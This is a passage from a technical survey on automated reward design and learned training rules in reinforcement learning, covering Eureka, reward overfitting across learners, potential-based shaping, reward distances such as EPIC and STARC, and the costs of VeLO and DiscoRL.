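The search method mattered more on some tasks than on others. In traffic signal control, where the agent gets informative feedback at every step, all the systems performed nearly the same. On the power grid, ARBO's reward kept the grid running for the full four weeks in more scenarios than any other system's, and most systems' rewards never did so. This difference resembles the one between narrow and wide search spaces in NAS.

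### The budgets side by side

| System | Candidates per task | Training runs behind the main score | Plain sampling with the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 400, in five searches | 5 new runs | Only for 32 candidates |
| LEARN-Opt | 400, in ten searches | 4 new seeds | No |
| RF-Agent | 80 or 512 | 5 seeds | No |
| ARBO | 72 or 128 | 1, with the search seed | No |

The candidate counts leave out language model use and human work on the prompts. ARBO's agent read about 45 times as much text per candidate as Eureka and wrote about six times as much. ARBO therefore leads Eureka with the same amount of robot training, but it uses the language model far more.

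### Faster running and thrown packages

Each of these systems can find a reward that raises its fitness score without producing the behaviour people wanted. Ma and colleagues tested this with the humanoid running task. They replaced the automatic training summaries with comments from a person who watched the robot and described, in everyday language, how it should move. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round in response. They then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the robot trained this way and one of it trained on Eureka's best original reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, which ran a little slower but had a steadier and safer gait.

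The study shows that people can prefer the reward with the lower fitness score, which here measured only forward speed. It compared only two trained robots, so it does not establish that human comments generally produce better rewards.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to detect such problems automatically. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, splits the instruction into subtasks. It then scores each subtask from videos of the trained agents and describes what went wrong. The system keeps the reward with the best average score and uses the descriptions to revise it.

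In one task, a humanoid robot has to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a target while keeping contact. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package. One of the Reward Design Agent's early rewards achieved full success, but the robot pushed with its torso instead of its hands. After the vision-language model detected this, the system multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by the weaker of the two hands' contact signals, so the robot earned nothing for forward motion if either hand lost contact.

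Lee and colleagues measured success with the benchmark's own test and had GPT-4.1 rate how well videos of each robot matched the instructions. Both systems used GPT-5 for the search, with the same compute and three seeds per task.

| Tasks | System | Success | Match with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |
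| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Reward Design Agent | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The two measures mostly agree on the tabletop tasks, where there are fewer ways to complete a task badly, but they rank the systems in opposite orders on the humanoid tasks. In the package task, the early reward that had full success scored 0.30 for following the instructions, and later revisions raised this to 0.68. In an ablation on that task and one tabletop task, adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised its average match with the instructions from 0.35 to 0.82, which suggests that the videos are the reason for the improvement.

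But the Reward Design Agent chose its rewards by a model's judgement of videos, and Lee and colleagues also used a model's judgement of videos to measure the match with instructions. Eureka chose its rewards by numerical results. On the humanoid tasks, each system did better on the measure closer to the one it had optimised. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 come from the same company and could make similar errors, so both might overrate the same reward. Human viewers, like the 20 students in Eureka's study, would be a more independent test, provided they saw robots from many searches and tasks.

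## Rewards that work only with the learner they were tuned on

Ma and colleagues trained every agent in the Eureka experiments with one algorithm, PPO. A reward's score, F(A(R)), depends on the learning algorithm A as well as the reward R, so a search that keeps A fixed finds a good reward for that A. The winning reward may score well because of something specific to the algorithm, such as a scale that suits its learning rate, and may lose its advantage with another algorithm. In 2023, one group tested rewards by changing the learner, and another by retraining the same learner from scratch.

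### The same rewards under different learners

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) call a reward overfit if it beats an alternative with the learners used to choose it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of learners. Trial and error creates many opportunities for this kind of overfitting. They surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

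Booth and colleagues' test world, Hungry Thirsty, is a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues used in 2009. As before, a thirsty animal cannot eat, and fitness is the number of steps without hunger. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the animal has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Booth and colleagues chose each of a reward's four numbers from a list of nine, removed rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, and kept the remaining 5,196.

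They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each state. They then changed either the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, or the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the estimates. For a smaller set of 107 human-written rewards, they compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks. The table shows how well the rankings of the rewards agreed.

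| Learners compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
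| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.07 means that about 53% of reward pairs had the same order in both settings, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Knowing which of two rewards was better at one discount factor barely helped predict which would be better at the other.

Some of this disagreement may be noise. When Yang and colleagues changed only the seed in their NAS experiments, tau was only 0.48, and the comparison here lacks a similar baseline of one learner run twice. The 107 rewards were also all reasonable attempts at the task, and noise can easily reorder close candidates. But noise cannot explain the largest differences. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 further training runs, agents with this reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000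 at 0.99.

Another reward averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Booth and colleagues chose it because this gap was so large, then trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The new averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap had nearly halved, as expected from selection bias, but it was still very large. The experiments therefore show that a reward's performance can depend heavily on the learner, but they leave some doubt about how often this happens.

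The best reward also usually changed with the algorithm. Only PPO and A2C had the same best reward out of the 107, which was the plain fitness measure with no bonus for drinking. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, rewarding agents only for being fed had worked very poorly. Those agents used an older algorithm and had 75,000 steps to learn, compared with a million here. Both results can be right, but a researcher with only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the task needs a reward for drinking.

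### Rewards designed by thirty experts

Booth and colleagues next asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to solve Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those who trained the ten best agents received a bonus. Each person tried 4.1 rewards on average. All but one added guidance to the plain fitness measure, although every algorithm on offer could learn from that measure alone.

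Sixteen of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward that was wrong for the task in at least one layout of the grid. Booth and colleagues checked this by calculating a near-optimal policy for each reward, so an unlucky training run could not make a valid reward look wrong. Twenty-five of the rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners.

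One participant's reward gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. When the food is nine steps from the water, an animal that sets off after drinking has only a 0.9^9, or 39%, chance of arriving before it is thirsty again. Staying beside the water earns 0.5 on most steps, so the best policy under this reward is to stay there and go hungry. The participant remarked during the session that an agent might collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Of the experts, 83% designed rewards by ranking how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider overlooking this accumulation the main cause of the invalid rewards.

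The study also reports that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their rewards. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout. An expert counted as having overfitted if any of their other rewards beat the submitted one by 20,000 steps under PPO, A2C or DDQN at standard settings. This figure is less reliable than the 53%. With about three discarded rewards and three algorithms, each expert had around nine chances to be counted, and 20,000 is only four steps per episode. The test also did not take into account the algorithm and settings that the expert had chosen, so it included experts who had simply picked a poor reward.

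Still, some of the losses were large. One expert discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. An automated search uses the same trial and error but runs many more trials, so it has more opportunities to fit the reward to the learner.

### A new agent on a frozen reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that a neural network learns from preferences. An agent produces short clips of behaviour, someone chooses the better clip of each pair, and the network adjusts its reward to fit those choices. The agent then trains on the updated reward and produces new clips. Researchers usually judge the learned reward by how well this same agent performs.

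The relearning test instead freezes the finished reward and trains a new agent on it from scratch. McKinney and colleagues simulated the human choices using a known true reward, so they could score both agents against it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original agent trained while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. They learned ten rewards for each training budget and trained five new agents on each reward.

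Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. Both used the same algorithm and settings, so the important difference was where they started. After 8 million steps of training, most of the clips showed good running, and the reward network had trained on few examples of the transition from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this made its reward a poor guide for a new agent, which starts out moving badly.

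A grid world with two rooms showed a related problem more directly. The true reward was for staying in the inner room, so the original agents rarely visited the outer one. The learned reward there was largely arbitrary, and sometimes higher than anywhere in the inner room. When a single network supplied the learned reward, nearly as many new agents did much worse than the original as did much better. Averaging five networks smoothed out such errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same either way, so their results alone would not have revealed the difference.

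These experiments are small, and in a simpler grid, training the original agent for longer did not harm the new agents. Searches like Eureka are less likely to fail this way because they train a new agent for every candidate reward, and Ma and colleagues trained five more on each final reward. All of those agents used PPO, however, so the rewards passed the relearning test but were not shown to work with another algorithm.

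### Changes that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Two rewards can have very different numbers and still have the same best policy. The simplest case is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a less obvious one, potential-based shaping. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

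R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. An agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it goes back, so it gains nothing overall by going in circles.

An example world has three states, a start, a middle and a goal, and a discount factor of 0.9. From the start the agent can move to the middle, and from there to the goal or back to the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The start and the goal have a potential of 0. The table shows the effect of giving the middle a potential of 5 or 20, and of a simple bonus of 4.5 for moving from the start to the middle.

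| | Original reward | Shaped, middle = 5 | Shaped, middle = 20 | Simple bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 4.5 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | 5 | −10 | 10 |
| Middle to start | 0 | −5 | −20 | 0 |
| Discounted total, straight to the goal | 9 | 9 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Discounted total, back and forth forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |
| Correlation with the original over the three moves | 1 | 0.54 | −0.26 | 0.89 |

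Going straight to the goal is still best under both shaped rewards, but under the simple bonus the agent gets more reward by moving back and forth forever without reaching the goal. Yet the bonus correlates at 0.89 with the original reward, while one of the harmless shaped rewards correlates negatively with it.

Ma and colleagues found that many of Eureka's rewards correlate only weakly with the human ones, but this is poor evidence of a new objective, because a reshaped version of the human reward could also correlate weakly with the original. A high correlation would be equally poor evidence that two rewards have the same best policy.

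Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every environment. Even potential-based shaping guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, and an agent may learn that policy much faster or slower. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates include the potentials. Shaping of this kind therefore changes the learner's starting estimates without changing its goal. The formula also contains the discount factor, so a reward shaped for one discount factor can lose its guarantee at another.

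### A distance that ignores shaping

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that removes shaping before it compares two rewards. It first converts each reward R into a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If someone raises the potential of s, the first term falls and the average rises by the same amount, so the change cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of moves and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones. In the three-state example, both shaped rewards would be at distance 0 from the original, and the simple bonus would not.

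Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to get round a wall. They compared several rewards with the true one, trained new agents on each, and scored the agents by the true reward, where values closer to zero are better. One of the methods, AIRL, learns a reward from demonstrations while training an agent.

| Reward | EPIC, moves by a random agent | EPIC, moves by random and expert agents | Agent trained alongside | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
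|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The AIRL rows show a relearning failure reported three years before the study by McKinney and colleagues. Agents trained alongside the learned rewards did as well as agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the learned rewards failed. EPIC detected the risk of this failure without training any agents.

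The last row shows a weakness of EPIC. Gleave and colleagues built Mirage to match the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. A random agent rarely reaches that spot, so a sample of its moves made Mirage look almost perfect. Sampling more widely also has risks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike those in their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

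Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proved in *STARC* that two rewards can rank all policies identically and still have an EPIC distance above zero. A small EPIC distance also does not limit how much of the achievable reward an agent might lose by training on the wrong reward function. Their own family of distances, STARC, avoids both problems by taking account of how the environment works. In small random environments, the correlation with the loss from using the wrong reward was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance.

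STARC distances can be hard to estimate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when the true value was 0. The estimate for the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the two were ranked correctly even though the values were misleading. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when only a small sample of transitions is available.

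Such a distance would be most useful for judging claims of discovery when it is small, because that would suggest the search had rediscovered the human reward in another form. A large distance would show that the rewards differ but not which is better. Neither result would show how well a particular algorithm learns from the new reward, since even rewards at distance 0 can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from.

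### Transfer tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tested transfer between algorithms with better results. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* trained neural networks to produce rewards that help an agent learn.

This 2025 work then tested the same rewards with algorithms that had not been used to train them, replacing Q-learning with the related SARSA and TD3 with PPO. Some types of reward still made learning faster or raised the final score, and the rewards did not seem to overfit to the original algorithm's settings. Booth and colleagues asked whether the ranking of many rewards stays the same. Their findings are compatible with these results, because a reward can keep helping after it stops being the best one available.

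Code rewards might transfer better than neural network rewards, since people can read them and remove anything arbitrary. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) had language models recover such rewards from demonstrations, without a task description or a fitness function based on the true reward. The model writes several programs that should give high values to states from expert demonstrations and low values to others. An evolutionary search keeps the programs that best separate the two, and the model revises them using the states they get wrong. In some experiments, an agent also trains on the best program, and its behaviour supplies new negative examples.

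On BabyAI, a set of small grid-world tasks with instructions, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for GRACE's programs to classify held-out states perfectly. New PPO agents trained on a single reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, an older method based on neural networks, reached 31% with 2,000 demonstrations per task. GRACE did less well on a door-matching task, with 35% success against 79% for the true reward, and it fell behind GAIL on a simulated humanoid.

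Perfect classification did not guarantee that an agent could learn. In a task with two doors, the first recovered reward was correct but gave so little guidance that the agent got stuck. Sapora and colleagues then asked the language model for a reward that rises steadily along the expert's path, and the agent learned the task. Nothing required this change to be potential-based, so it might have changed which policy was best. All the agents in the comparison used the same PPO code, network and settings, so the comparison was fair but did not test whether the rewards work with other learners.

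Other recent experiments change the environment and keep the same learner. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), a reward learned for landing a simulated spacecraft still produced a good policy after the experimenters added wind, though this was tested on only one task. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds such changes into the search. Agents train in one version of a simulated robot task, the search tunes the reward shaping on versions with altered physics, and the final test uses versions used in neither step. This guards against a reward that suits only the physics of the training environment.

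*Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses a learned reward as a potential and keeps task success as the main reward, to keep errors in the learned reward from doing harm. But the model's only input is camera images, which do not show the full state, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping no longer applies.

A reward may also fail even when its best policy solves the task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* follows an earlier experiment by the same group, in which PPO agents had a hand-designed reward for keeping simulated needs satisfied. Solving the task was the best policy under that reward, but when the agents could reset their needs with a low-penalty action, they learned to do that instead. The new experiment used the reward found by CMA-ES and gave the agents a reset action with no penalty. Learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than PPO agents that had only the task reward.

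### Rewards meant for one learner

A reward does not always need to transfer. The learner A is part of the reward design problem, so a team may have set out to find a reward that works best with one particular A. If the team needs only a working robot in a familiar environment, it can keep the trained policy and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward.

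Booth and colleagues propose that designers write two versions of the reward. One defines the problem and stays fixed, so that everyone can use it to compare results. The other is a setting of the learner, which designers may tune as freely as the learning rate. Eureka already has both, since its fitness function is fixed and its searched reward is tuned. On this view, Eureka's result is a better way to train PPO on a given task, and a fair comparison would tune the human reward a similar amount.

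This defence does not cover a team that publishes a reward for others to use with their own algorithms, or presents it as a description of what people want. It also weakens as learners improve. McKinney and colleagues cite experiments in which larger agents sometimes earned more of a flawed reward and less of the true one, so a reward that is safe with the agent used in the search may fail with a more capable one.

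## Learned training rules and the cost of finding them: VeLO and DiscoRL

In reward design, researchers search for a reward and keep the learning algorithm fixed. Other researchers fix a set of tasks and search for the rule that trains networks on them. People can reuse such a rule on tasks that its developers never saw. This reuse affects which comparison is fair, and it may make a search worthwhile even if the search takes far more compute than any one task would justify.

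### How a training rule is learned

A network learns by repeatedly changing its weights to lower its loss. Each step calculates a gradient g, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and an optimiser turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest optimiser uses the formula

w_next = w − αg,

where the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser, also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network U, which has weights θ of its own:

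w_next = w − U(g, …; θ).

Finding a good θ is called meta-learning, and it takes two nested loops. The inner loop uses U to train a network on a task. The outer loop measures how well the network trained and adjusts θ so that the next networks will train better. As in NAS, testing each candidate θ requires a full training run.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest such effort. In its learned rule, a tiny network calculates the change to each weight of the model being trained, and a larger network sets the tiny network's weights using summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. The outer loop tries random variations of the rule's parameters, θ, and moves θ towards those that gave a lower final training loss. It ran on a wide variety of small tasks, using between 1,000 and 4,000 accelerators for about four weeks, for a total of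 about 4,000 TPU-months.

### VeLO's results on its own benchmark

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to train on one accelerator in under an hour. They ran VeLO once per task and Adam 15 times with different learning rates, keeping Adam's best run. To match the training loss VeLO reached in 10,000 steps, Adam needed more than four times as many steps on about half the tasks and more than 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 settings of NAdamW, a more elaborate variant of Adam, on over 85% of the tasks.

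These baselines had generous tuning budgets, so the usual complaint about poorly tuned baselines does not apply. The tasks are a bigger concern, because they resembled the ones VeLO was trained on. VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark.

Metz and colleagues also looked for failures and found several. VeLO did worse than tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million weights, and got worse on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it did worse than an untuned baseline that used a quarter as much data per step. It also did worse than default Adam at training a simulated four-legged robot by reinforcement learning.

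### The retest

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO on four MLCommons tasks: classifying images (ImageNet), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), predicting ad clicks (Criteo) and predicting molecular properties (OGBG). They compared it with five hand-designed optimisers, each with one default setting and no tuning. They ran every optimiser three times on each task.

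They measured how long each optimiser took to reach a target, using the median of the three runs. They set the targets from the best median performance at 75% of the time limit. A score of 1 in the table means an optimiser was fastest on every task.

| Optimiser | Training targets reached | Training score | Validation targets reached | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.24 |
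| NAdamW | 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Two forms of gradient descent with momentum | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, planned for the full time | 1 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, planned for 75% of the time | 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.74 |

On all four tasks, Adam was the fastest at reducing the training loss, which VeLO's outer loop had optimised. VeLO's large speedup therefore did not carry over to these tasks, even against an untuned baseline.

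The last two rows differ in the one setting that VeLO requires, the planned number of steps. VeLO improves fastest near the end of its planned run, so it reaches targets late when the plan covers the full time. Planning for 75% of that time avoids the delay. It let VeLO reach the training target on Criteo but made it miss the one on OGBG, and Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO does need tuning.

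On validation data, however, VeLO did best. Rezk and colleagues suggest that it benefited from fitting the training data less closely, since several of the tasks are prone to overfitting. That may be true, but validation performance matters more than training loss to someone who wants a useful model. A stronger objection is that tuning the baselines could erase VeLO's advantage. On ImageNet, VeLO reached about 73% validation accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the best untuned baseline and 77.5% for a tuned one.

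The retest is small, and only two of its tasks were among the six in the original MLCommons comparison. But measuring running time is an improvement, because VeLO's published speedups are measured in steps, and VeLO's steps can take longer. In timing runs by Rezk and colleagues, a VeLO step took about 18% longer than a baseline step on ImageNet and 39% longer on Criteo, but hardly any longer on the other two tasks.

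### Learned optimisers since VeLO

Later work includes more specialised optimisers such as OPEN (2024), which trains reinforcement learning agents and takes account of signs that a network is losing its ability to learn. For learned reinforcement learning algorithms in general, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between the methods for finding them. Adam is still in regular use in 2026, even in research on learned training rules.

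### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, learns the loss that an optimiser reduces, rather than how the optimiser changes the weights to reduce it. Its forerunner appeared in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020). The full system followed in *Nature* in 2025, and *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises how it works.

Most reinforcement learning algorithms have agents predict something that a person has defined, such as the total future reward after an action. A DiscoRL agent also makes predictions that have no assigned meaning. A neural network called the meta-network takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets for the agent's predictions and policy. The agent adjusts its own network to move closer to these targets.

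The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Many agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that the agents earn more reward. After discovery, the meta-network stays fixed and can train new agents from scratch. Some of the predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards, and others anticipated how random the agent's future choices would be.

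People still chose the environments, their rewards, the agents' networks, and the meta-network's inputs and outputs. The reward in a game is its score, so DiscoRL's main claim is about the discovered rule, not about what people want from an agent.

Oh and colleagues produced two versions:

| Version | Environments used for discovery | Environments used only for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
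| Disco103 | The same games plus ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, more than earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human-level performance. But the outer loop optimised the rule on the same 57 games, so this is not a held-out test.

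The other benchmarks are better evidence. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including some with very different observations and actions from the environments used to discover the rule. The rule also worked for agents with far more weights than those used to find it. This is an important test because Booth and colleagues had found that the ranking of rewards often changes with the learner. These results support the claim about the rule, but supporting a claim about the search would require comparing DiscoRL's outer loop with simpler ways of finding a rule on the same budget.

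That budget was large. Discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*.

### Tests of Disco103 by other researchers

Gaspard, an independent researcher, compared the released Disco103 rule with DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on six human-designed tasks. He trained five agents per task with each method for 4 million steps. He also ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure with much less compute, about 616 GPU-hours, using 16 artificial games generated by random neural networks. The table gives average final scores, and higher is better.

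| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better than Disco103 on four of the six tasks. The differences on Acrobot and Breakout are clear, but the difference on Seaquest is well within the variation between agents. Although Disco103 was discovered using Breakout among other games, it did barely better there than a rule with random weights.

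Gaspard used small networks that read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen, and he trained them for fewer steps than the 200 million used for DiscoRL's published Atari agents. He was not trying to reproduce the *Nature* results. His experiments show that Disco103 is not a reliable replacement for DQN with small agents and short training, but they do not contradict its performance at full size.

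He made only one discovery run, but it is the closest thing here to an independent reproduction of the search. His rule beat the untrained one on all 26 games he tried, including ten not used in discovery, but it lost to DQN on most of the 26. On the artificial games, agents learning from the untrained rule did about as well as agents acting at random. In the DARTS search space, by contrast, almost any random architecture was good. Since agents learn nothing from a random training rule, a search that finds a working one has clearly achieved something. It is less clear whether the result improves on hand-designed rules by enough to justify the compute used to find it.

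Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 on tasks where agents cooperate, which DiscoRL's developers had not designed it for. The main baseline was MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. On a navigation task, MAPPO was ahead after about 131,000 steps, but Disco103 was ahead after eight times as many. The ranking therefore depended on how long the agents were trained, as it had for the finalists in Li and Talwalkar's NAS experiments.

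In a cooking game, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with but 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103 agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li varied the learning rate and the incentive to explore over 432 runs, and used new seeds for their confirmation experiments. Both steps make it less likely that a lucky setting produced the differences.

### A learned reward for walking robots

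The same two loops can learn a reward. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Lu and colleagues searched for rewards for embodied agents, which control a real or simulated body. The inner loop trains the agent, and the outer loop adjusts the reward to minimise regret, roughly the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible. The researchers report faster learning and better adaptation across tasks, and present the method as a way to discover optimal reward functions.

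A later paper with the same first author shows what such a claim can depend on. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control*, start with a handmade reward R†, which combines terms for speed, balance, safety and a natural gait. A neural network then learns a new reward R while the agent trains. The outer loop maximises

(the agent's total reward under R†) − λ × (the disagreement between R and R† about which actions are good).

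The handmade reward is therefore the fitness function, and the formula cannot correct it where it doesn't match what people want. Lu and colleagues write that the robot can "autonomously infer what to optimize", but this claim is too strong because people had already specified what to optimize in R†.

The method's practical results are more convincing. Training was faster with its rewards than with the original rewards or those from two other reward-learning methods. This held on four simulated robots, with five runs each, using both PPO and another algorithm, SAC. On a simulated humanoid, the learned reward reduced a measure of energy use by 12% compared with the handmade one. The trained policy was then run on a real robot, which walked without falling in 90% of trials, though the paper gives no such figure for the handmade reward.

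Two controls would strengthen the comparison. The learning curves count only the agent's training steps, not the compute used to update the reward. A fair baseline would use that much compute to tune the weights of the terms in R†. The agents also trained while the reward was changing, so the finished reward still needs the relearning test of McKinney and colleagues.

### Learning rules written as code

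Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, had language models write and revise complete learning rules as programs. They adapted REvolve, a system for evolving rewards written as code, and banned several standard techniques so that the search would find unusual rules. The results are therefore novel partly because of this ban.

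Each candidate trained agents on five tasks with five seeds per task. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a run of ten generations took about 1,200 GPU-hours. The team made four runs. The best score in the population rose throughout, but it could hardly have fallen, because new candidates replaced only the weakest ones.

After the search, a language model proposed a range for each numerical setting in the best rules. Sygkounas and colleagues drew random settings from these ranges, tested them and kept the best. They report that the tuned rules were competitive with PPO, SAC and other established algorithms. The extra tuning is reasonable, since a good rule can fail with bad settings, but it should be counted as part of the search. A fair comparison would also give PPO and SAC the same number of tuning trials on the same tasks.

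### When a search pays for itself

Developers of reusable rules often defend a large search by amortisation, which means spreading its cost over many later uses. If the search costs C and each use saves s, the search pays for itself after

N = C / s

uses. Only new tasks count, as Rezk and colleagues point out, because the search has already solved the tasks it trained on.

VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months are about 2.92 million TPU-hours. The table compares this with several possible savings, treating all accelerators as equal. The first two rows use the tuning budgets from VeLO's own benchmark, count each run as a full hour and ignore differences in final loss. The last two rows use times from the retest, where the ImageNet runs used two GPUs.

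| What VeLO replaces | Saving per use | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 one-hour runs of Adam | 14 hours | about 209,000 |
| 1,000 one-hour runs of NAdamW | 999 hours | about 2,900 |
| One untuned NAdamW run to the ImageNet validation target | 2.7 hours | about 1.1 million |
| One untuned Adam run to the ImageNet training target | None, since VeLO missed the target | Never |

VeLO may need only a few thousand uses to save as much compute as its training took, or it may never do so, depending almost entirely on what people would have done without it. Someone who would have run 1,000 tuning trials saves a lot of compute, but few people tune that much.

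Failures reduce the saving further. If VeLO fails on a fraction q of tasks and the user then tunes Adam with 15 runs, the average task takes 1 + 15q hours with VeLO and 15 hours without it, so the saving is 14 − 15q hours. If VeLO fails on one task in five, the saving falls to 11 hours and the number of uses needed rises to about 265,000.

The same calculation applies to DiscoRL. Spread over 1,000 uses, the compute used to discover Disco103 comes to about 123 core-hours per use. To justify that, Disco103 would have to save at least that much compute each time, or produce agents that are enough better to be worth it.

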